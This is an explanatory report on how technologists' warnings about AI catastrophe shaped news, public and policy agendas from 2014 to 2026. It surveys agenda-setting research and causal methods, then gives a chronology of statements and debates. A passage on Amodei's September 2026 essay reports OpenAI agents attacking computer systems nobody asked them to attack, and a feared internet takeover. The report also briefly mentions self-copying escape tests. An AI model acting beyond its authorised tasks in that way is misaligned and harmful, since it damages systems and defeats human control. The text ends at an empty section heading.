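# How Prominent Technologists Shaped Public and Policy Agendas on AI Catastrophe

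## How an issue gains attention, and how influence is measured

Since 2014, some of the best-known people in the technology industry have said publicly that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and some have said it could end the human species. They include Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and the heads of two companies that build the most capable systems, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Others in the industry dismiss the danger, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Over the same period, AI became a large subject of news coverage, opinion polls and legislation. People disagree about how much these statements contributed to that, and they could still disagree even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

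A prominent technologist is a technology founder, chief executive or major investor whose statements are news in themselves. The last condition matters most. When Musk posts about AI, newspapers report it even if he says nothing new. The definition excludes academic researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and ordinary employees of AI companies, even when they give the same warnings. Joint statements are harder to classify. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published the "pause letter", which asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's model GPT-4. Both researchers and chief executives signed it, so prominent technologists were responsible for only part of any effect it had.

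### From news coverage to public concern

Research on how issues become important usually starts from a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. They interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and ranked the issues by how many voters named them as important. They also ranked the same issues by how much attention the voters' news sources gave them. The two rankings nearly matched. McCombs and Shaw attributed the match to a process they called agenda-setting, in which heavy coverage leads people to think an issue is important, whatever opinion they form about it.

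A match between rankings does not show which one changed first. Editors may have covered what readers already cared about, or both may have been reacting to the war in Vietnam. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, addressed this problem by controlling the news themselves. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch recordings of the previous evening's network news on four days, and secretly added stories about weak American defences to the recordings that some of them saw. Those viewers moved defence from sixth to second in a list of eight national problems, while its rank did not change in the control group. In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second. Inflation did not rise, probably because participants had already scored its importance at 18.5 out of a possible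 20. The groups had only 13 to 15 people each, but the inflation result suggests that an obscure issue, as AI catastrophe was in 2014, has more room to rise than one that already worries everyone.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small news outlets to publish stories on approved subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote about 13,000 extra posts in the broad policy area of the stories, equal to roughly 63 percent of one normal day's volume. This figure measures how much people posted, not whether their opinions changed.

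### Three agendas, and traffic between them

Researchers now distinguish the media agenda (what news outlets cover), the public agenda (what citizens think important) and the policy agenda (what officials and legislators work on). In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) argue that officials can drive media coverage and public concern as well as respond to them. News outlets report on what officials do, and this coverage can raise public concern, which brings more official activity. They describe such a loop in American crime policy in the mid-1980s, which began with rising crime and continued after the crime rate had stopped climbing. On their account, the media may amplify an issue more often than they start it.

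They also report that media attention influenced how fast a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it passed. Media coverage of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning led to legislation.

A prominent technologist can reach the media agenda through an interview, the public directly through a post to millions of followers, and the policy agenda through a private meeting with a senator that newspapers may never report. A study that finds no effect on media coverage therefore cannot rule out an effect on government.

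### Framing

Agenda-setting concerns how much attention an issue gets, while framing concerns how people understand it. A frame emphasises a particular definition of the problem, its cause and its remedy. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies innovation, competition and ethics as three frames in American debate about AI.

When a company uses a language model to sort job applications, people can frame the same software in four ways, each with different policy responses. Under the innovation frame, the model is a source of productivity, and the sensible response is to fund research and train more people to build such systems. Someone who thinks in terms of competition asks whether a Chinese firm will soon have a better model, and wants faster development at home and limits on the sale of advanced chips. Under the ethics frame, the important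 fact might be that the model marks down applications from women, and the remedy is an audit or a rule that makes the employer liable. A fourth person sees the model as a step towards systems that humans will be unable to control and that might kill them, and wants safety tests before release, licences for the largest models, or a halt to training.

Schiff's study covers 2017 to 2019 and has no separate frame for human survival, though Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame has since become more popular. Under the study's three-frame scheme, a speech about extinction and a speech about biased hiring could both count as ethics, so counting frames cannot show whether one concern displaced the other. Speakers can also combine frames, for example by saying that AI might end humanity and that a careful American company should therefore build it first.

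### From attention to law

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon offered the most widely used account of what a policy needs besides attention. He described three streams that flow through government more or less independently. As *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes them, the problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as requiring government action. The policy stream consists of proposals, which do better if they are technically workable. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and shifts in the public mood. Policy can change when the streams meet, during brief openings that Kingdon called policy windows.

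Somebody usually has to bring a problem and a solution together. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define policy entrepreneurs as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting policy change. These entrepreneurs typically have a favoured solution already and look for a problem to attach it to. Signé also discusses "problem brokers", who press a problem on officials without proposing a solution. A chief executive who says on a podcast that AI might kill everyone is acting as a problem broker. If the same executive asks a Senate committee to create a licensing agency, he is acting as a policy entrepreneur, and it becomes reasonable to ask who would gain from the licences.

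Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) argue in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* that large technology firms now play several roles across all the streams and stages of policymaking. Signé, summarizing this line of work, mentions lobbying and research funding among the methods these firms use. When a law follows a chief executive's warning, the company's lobbying may have influenced the law more than the warning did.

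Policy windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden and visible event, usually a disaster, that draws attention to a problem. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as one. Unlike a bridge collapse, which points to a particular failure, the launch drew officials' attention to AI without showing which AI problem they should solve. Not every focusing event opens a window. Signé, citing work by Thomas Birkland, says it depends on whether the public was already interested, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. By that reasoning, a famous person's warning should have more influence where advocates have already written a proposal.

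DeLeo and colleagues report the criticism that researchers who use Kingdon's account do not define and measure its main concepts consistently. Almost any law, once passed, can be explained as a meeting of three streams aided by a policy entrepreneur. Crediting a technologist with the law requires some idea of what would have happened if the technologist had said nothing.

### Counting texts and testing readers

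Content analysis turns text into counts. Researchers collect articles, write rules for sorting them and apply the rules, and the results depend heavily on who or what does the sorting. Schiff used lists of keywords and counted a text under a frame if it contained any word from that frame's list. This method can easily process 4.9 million tweets, but it works less well on long newspaper articles, which tend to contain words from several lists. Of 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI, 5,170 counted as innovation, and more than 3,900 each as ethics and competition.

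Human readers can judge what a text is mainly about, but reading by hand limits the sample size. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 318 opinion pieces in the Swedish press that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics divided the pieces among themselves and coded each as raising no risk, a short-term risk or a long-term risk. They counted a risk only if it was part of the core argument. The team also tried a language model on the task and judged its coding of risk unreliable.

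Other researchers have had better results on easier tasks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the model GPT-4o to search a collection of 31,252 articles for those that described an effect of AI. When tested on 300 articles that the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.82 out of a perfect score of 1. The collection may be a bigger problem. The researchers' software could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls, so the results describe news that is free to read.

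Counting articles, however well they are sorted, doesn't measure how readers respond to them. Researchers study that with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to read different texts. One group might read that a famous chief executive fears extinction, another might read the same words from an unknown professor, and a third might read about something else. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the groups were assigned at random, a clear difference between their average answers must come from the texts. Comparing the executive with the professor is especially useful because it isolates what fame adds to a warning. But respondents read one text attentively and answer a few minutes later. In ordinary life, they would skim it among many others, some of which contradict it, and the effect may be gone within a week.

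### GPT-4 and the pause letter

Nobody can publish the pause letter in some randomly chosen weeks and withhold it in others. For single events like this, researchers use an interrupted time series. They measure something regularly, say the number of articles about AI risk each week, and check whether the series breaks from its earlier path when the event occurs. The usual equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

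Here Yₜ is the number of articles in week t, and T is the week of the event. Dₜ equals 0 before week T and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level of coverage, and β₁ is its weekly trend before the event. β₂, the term of most interest, is the jump in coverage in week T, measured from the level the old trend would have produced. β₃ is the change in the trend after the event, which is negative if interest fades. εₜ is everything else that affects coverage in week t. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event.

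That assumption is false for the pause letter. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about a week before the letter came out. GPT-4 was a large news story in its own right, and it probably helped to prompt the letter, which used GPT-4 as its benchmark. This makes the release a confounder, meaning that it affected both the supposed cause (the letter) and the supposed effect (the attention that followed).

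The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose GPT-4 permanently added γ articles a week, starting in the week before the letter. The correct equation then needs another term, γGₜ, where Gₜ is a switch that turns on in that week. An analyst who leaves it out, and who has n weeks of data from before the letter, will on average estimate the jump as

β₂ + γ(1 − 4/n)

With a year of data, n is 52 and the bracket equals about 0.92. Suppose GPT-4 added 60 articles a week and the letter added none (these numbers are invented). The analyst would still find a jump of about 55 articles and credit it to the letter, because only one of the 52 earlier weeks contains any GPT-4 coverage, and that coverage barely affects the earlier trend line.

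Putting γGₜ back into the equation is of limited help, because weekly data provide only the one week between the release and the letter from which to estimate γ. If another story displaced AI coverage that week, the estimate of γ will be too low and the estimated effect of the letter too high. Daily counts supply a few more observations, though coverage of GPT-4 may have taken days to build. It is better to count the articles that mention the letter. Even this count overstates the letter's influence, since some journalists would have written about AI risk that month anyway and used the letter as their occasion.

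### When one series predicts another

Many questions about influence involve no single event. Technologists make statements every week, newspapers print stories every week, and each may respond to the other. Vector autoregression is a method for several such series at once. It predicts each series from its own recent past and the recent past of the others. With two weeks of memory, the equation for coverage C, given statements S, is

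Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + d₁Sₜ₋₁ + d₂Sₜ₋₂ + uₜ

where a is a constant and uₜ is the part that the past fails to predict. A matching equation has S on the left. The test that goes with the method, named after the economist Clive Granger, asks whether d₁ and d₂ are both zero. If they are, past statements add nothing to a forecast that already uses past coverage. If they are not, statements "Granger-cause" coverage, an unfortunate phrase for what is only a finding about prediction. The test can succeed in both directions, which would fit the feedback loops that Wolfe and colleagues describe.

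Schiff applied vector autoregression, with two weekly lags, to tweets about AI from the public, tweets about AI from members of Congress and articles in the *New York Times*. The public's tweets accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention. Schiff cautions that the data contain only 1,477 congressional tweets in three years, and that the models leave out focusing events, which might have influenced both the public and Congress.

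Timing can mislead even when data are plentiful. Suppose a Senate committee announces a hearing on AI for next month. Chief executives give interviews in the weeks before the hearing, and senators post about AI on the day it takes place. The interviews pass Granger's test because they come first and improve the forecast of the posts, but the committee's decision caused both.

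## What prominent technologists said about AI catastrophe, 2014 to 2026

Any test of the technologists' influence has to start with who spoke first, which danger they named and what they wanted done about it. Their statements vary a great deal, though news reports often group them together as "AI warnings". One famous letter called for more research, another called for a temporary halt, and some of the best-known speakers held different positions in different years.

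### First warnings, 2014 to 2017

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the book, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said AI was probably our biggest existential threat and compared building it to "summoning the demon". He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some national or international oversight.

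In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues wrote in the *Independent*, a British newspaper, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In December of that year, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015 was much calmer. Its signers included Musk, Hawking, Bengio, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They wrote about AI's benefits and its "potential pitfalls", never mentioned extinction, and asked for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. An attached research agenda covered topics from legal liability for self-driving cars to the control of machines smarter than humans. The wording was so mild that a signature is poor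 evidence that the signer feared a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, also signed, and in 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous".

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate its development. In June he joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that fear of AI slipping out of human control motivated OpenAI's creation, and that the founders thought a nonprofit was the most trustworthy structure for the work.

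On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He asked for a government agency to learn about the technology before writing rules for it, and argued that it would be too late to regulate AI after something had gone wrong.

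### The letters and hearings of 2023

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the pause letter of 22 March 2023, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Russell. The signatories asked whether we ought to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilization. The propaganda and the job losses could happen without any machine escaping control.

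The signers wanted governments to impose the six-month pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They made so many requests that almost any later AI law will match at least one, so a match alone is weak evidence that the letter led to the law.

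Several technologists opposed the letter's call for a pause but did not dismiss the risk. Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. The investor Reid Hoffman called the letter virtue signalling.

On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check compliance. He wanted lighter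 treatment for small companies and open-source projects. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about a threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and his testimony barely touched on extinction.

Altman was more direct six days later, in a post with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They said superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their advice not to "water down the focus" by applying similar standards to much weaker technology.

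On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a 22-word sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Gates signed it, but Musk did not. Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also signed, as did more than 100 other professors and researchers. The statement warns of extinction but proposes no specific policy, which made it easy for Altman and Gates to sign, though they had not backed the pause letter. David Krueger, an academic then at Cambridge, came up with the idea for the statement, but news reports focused on the chief executives.

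Amodei testified before the Senate in July. He focused on misuse, warning that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. He asked for testing and auditing of new models, tighter security for chips and models, and funding for research on measuring what AI systems can do.

### Zuckerberg, Andreessen, Huang and Sacks

Some technologists opposed the warnings from the start. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to dinner in 2014 and brought along some of his AI researchers to talk him out of his fears. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. If that account is right, Zuckerberg already believed in 2014, before there was any AI law, that Musk's statements could influence the policy agenda.

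Zuckerberg later made his views public. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he replied "more hysterical". In July 2017, about a week after Musk spoke to the governors, he said in a live broadcast that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible", since AI would prevent car accidents and diagnose disease. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg's argument had changed by April 2024, when he said that nothing the industry would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of an existential risk, a claim that did not cover later years. In July 2025, when he announced that his company, now called Meta, would pursue superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

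Marc Andreessen published the fullest rebuttal, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He argues that fear of murderous AI is a category error, because evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people write and own, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Andreessen accepts that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, but he thinks existing laws already cover most of what they might do and that defenders should use AI too. He sees Chinese dominance of the technology as the greatest danger, and therefore wants companies large and small to build as fast as they can, with no government protection for the large ones. In a manifesto that October he made his own catastrophe argument, writing that slowing AI would cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

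Huang has mostly dismissed the question. When a *New Yorker* writer raised human obsolescence with him in 2023, he said AI worked no differently from a microwave and only processed data. Yet the same article quotes him telling an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. He has since become more combative. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" that helped neither the public nor governments.

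David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That August he posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but that the top models were closely matched. In October he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws, which he wanted to replace with a single federal standard.

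Some of these arguments can become outdated more easily than others. If Andreessen is right that software cannot have goals, no improvement in AI would affect his argument. Sacks, and Zuckerberg in his later statements, made claims about what AI was doing at the time or would do within a year, which can stop being true as AI changes. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors across the industry, which was close to the development Sacks had said was missing.

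### Changes of position

Altman's public position changed the most. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction, and the only specific downside in it is disruption to the job market. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, although he had asked another Senate committee for a licensing agency two years earlier. He never dropped the subject entirely, and in a June 2025 essay he still put solving alignment (getting AI systems to do what people really want) ahead of spreading the benefits.

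When Altman resumed his warnings in 2026, they were at first about people with too much power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes widespread flourishing as possible but not guaranteed, then immediately discusses who will hold power. In a podcast interview that summer, he also worried about AI acting on its own and escaping human control, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Although that article suggests his remarks about a few powerful companies were aimed at Amodei, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei a few weeks later.

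Musk kept warning about AI after starting a company to build it. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter, and announced it in July, before the six-month pause he had asked for would have ended. He said then that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would build a "maximally curious" AI that would find humanity too interesting to destroy. At a British government summit on AI safety in November 2023, he called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity and asked for a "third-party referee". In August 2024 he endorsed a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed.

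Amodei has consistently said that the risk is serious, but he has changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. In October 2024 he published a long essay on how good life with AI could be, partly to shed a reputation as a "doomer". In January 2026 he wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilization-scale damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He still proposed a mild remedy at first, saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", which would require every leading AI company to disclose its safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

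In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made the strongest appeal of the period, calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Bengio and Hinton signed, along with Wozniak, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, and various celebrities and political figures, but none of the three AI company heads did.

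### September 2026

Employees of AI companies have also issued warnings. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of a safety team at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Axios reported. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that listed human extinction among the risks. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence critics and to let staff raise concerns with outsiders, but did not ask for a pause in AI development.

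On 8 September 2026, a warning from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had resigned, reached a much larger audience. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He left Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity, and posted that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quotes two current Anthropic employees who confirmed this. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years.

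Coxon accused both of his former employers of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that Coxon wanted the industry to coordinate and did not think companies should settle safety questions in private.

The chief executives spoke four days later, on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz also writes that Musk had not joined any earlier call for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter.

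By the morning of 11 September, Solender was already reporting that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, so whatever the chief executives contributed that weekend, they did not start the alarm. Coxon had a much smaller following than Musk, but his employer, Anthropic, was famous. His post might have attracted little attention if the company had been obscure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks. He said he had changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and because of an incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds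 of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse would follow if AI became more powerful without safeguards. The internet takeover scenario is much more specific than anything in the extinction statement, though it would fall well short of extinction.

His plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents competitors from coordinating. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing progress does not mean halting it. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because, he said, the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.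 He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Sacks, by then out of government, answered the same night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. President Trump dismissed the calls two days later as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

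### From a slowdown to limits on capability

Later in September, Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for shared international standards for the most capable AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would govern the pace of the most advanced development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely.

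On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence can exceed human ability. They still described continued work on smarter AI as imperative in their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles in a commentary with the same title. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. In Downes's reading, the proposal amounts to no limits at all.

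The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 Altman had asked for a specific kind of agency with the power to revoke licences, whereas the 2026 proposal describes a graver danger and is vaguer about enforcement.

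The table lists the main statements in order of date. "Scientist" and "employee" mark speakers who are not prominent technologists.

| Speaker | Date | Risk named | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | August–October 2014 | Humanity's biggest existential threat | National or international oversight |
| Hawking (scientist) | December 2014 | End of the human race | None in particular |
| Musk, Hassabis and many scientists | January 2015 | Unspecified "pitfalls" | Research on reliable and beneficial AI |
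| Altman | February–March 2015 | Threat to humanity's existence | Government regulation of superhuman AI |
| Musk | July 2017 | Threat to civilization | An agency to study AI, then regulate it |
| Zuckerberg | July 2017 | None; called doomsday talk irresponsible | None |
| Musk, Wozniak, Bengio and over 30,000 others | March 2023 | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by machines, loss of control | Six-month pause, regulators, audits, liability |
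| Altman | 16 May 2023 | "Significant harm to the world" | Licensing agency, safety standards, audits |
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Gates, Hinton and others | 30 May 2023 | Extinction | "Global priority", no specific measure |
| Andreessen | June 2023 | Chinese dominance of AI; misuse | Fast development under existing laws |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Biological attacks | Testing, auditing, security, measurement research |
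| Huang | November 2023 | None; compared AI to a microwave | A human in the loop when AI learns |
| Altman | May 2025 | Loss of America's lead | No government approval before release |
| Sacks | August–October 2025 | Regulation driven by fear | One federal standard in place of state laws |
| Wozniak, Branson, Hinton, Bengio and others | October 2025 | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Prohibition until proven safe and publicly supported |
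| Amodei | January 2026 | Damage on the scale of a civilization | Transparency laws |
| Coxon (employee) | 8 September 2026 | Death of everyone by 2030 | Industry coordination, safety decisions made in the open |
| Amodei, with support from Musk, Altman and Hassabis | 12 September 2026 | AI agents seizing the internet; loss of control | Embedded evaluators, coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Loss of control; misuse | Law with audits, evaluators and speed limits |
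| Altman and Brockman | 30 November 2026 | Loss of human control over the future | Shared, adjustable limits on capability |

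## Three accounts of what the warnings did

Some critics say the warnings drew attention away from the damage AI was already doing, which benefited the companies whose leaders issued them. Supporters say the warnings got governments to consider a danger they had ignored. Others think the people who issued the warnings mattered much less than ChatGPT, competition with China and the technologists who opposed new rules. The three accounts are partly compatible, but each depends on causal claims that conflict with the other two.

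### Attention taken from present harms

The complaint about distraction began within days of the pause letter, which cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media. But they thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, calls the harms of AI "real and present" and blames the people and corporations that deploy it.

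The extinction statement brought more objections. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called extinction risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" and complained that it had taken over the debate about what regulation should fix. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said it "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". The editors of *Nature* joined them in late June 2023. Price (2023), a philosopher who thinks the editors were wrong, quotes their main charge in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the idea of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

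These critics were mostly defending work on present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and job loss. Their combined argument has four premises:

1. Attention and money for AI's problems are limited.
2. Talk of extinction took a large share of both.
3. Present harms therefore got less than they otherwise would have.
4. AI companies gained, because talk of extinction costs them little and makes their products look powerful.

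Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, writing in Undark, defends the claim about limits. He accepts that in theory people can attend to immediate and distant dangers at once, but "in practice, money and attention are finite", and he thinks the signers of the extinction statement partly admitted this by asking for a "priority". Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety research, disagrees in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that if warnings about catastrophe make people take AI's effects on society more seriously, the total money and attention grow, and some of the increase may go to addressing present harms.

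Crowding out occurs when a rise in attention or money for one risk causes a fall for another, so a claim of crowding out is always a claim about what would otherwise have happened. Suppose, as an invented example, that newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 90 about present harms and 10 about catastrophe. After a famous warning they print 200, of which 120 are about present harms and 80 about catastrophe. The share about present harms has fallen from 90 to 60 percent, but the number has risen by a third. The warning may still have crowded out coverage of present harms. If the launch of ChatGPT would have raised the number of those articles to 150 without the warning, then the warning reduced it by 30.

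Calo's premise is also more plausible for Senate hearings than for news coverage. A newspaper can make room for more AI stories by dropping stories about something else, but a Senate subcommittee with time for a few AI hearings a year can't easily add more.

The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* offers a Canadian example that bears on whether extinction took a large share of attention. Artists and civil liberties groups there wrote two letters about AI, and neither received as much attention as the pause letter. The comparison is weak because Musk signed the pause letter, which might have had more coverage whatever its subject. The pause letter also mentioned propaganda and job losses, so it is hard to call it a letter about extinction alone. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* addresses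 those parts of the letter, accepting that misinformation and effects on labour are risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

The critics did get a hearing. In December 2023 the Senate held a private forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" and invited the head of Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of AI (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). Proponents of the distraction argument can reply that she had to spend her time on a subject someone else had chosen. This is a fair point about agenda-setting, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because inviting critics and excluding them would both count as evidence for it.

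The most disputed claim is that the warnings drew attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined this distraction argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found it largely unsupported. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement, which suggests that politicians had not forgotten present harms. But O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that although the order mentions discrimination and labour, it puts its most forceful duties on developers of very large models, defined by the amount of computation used to train them. On this view, judging whether present harms were neglected means comparing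 what the order requires with what it only mentions, rather than counting the topics it covers.

### What the companies stood to gain

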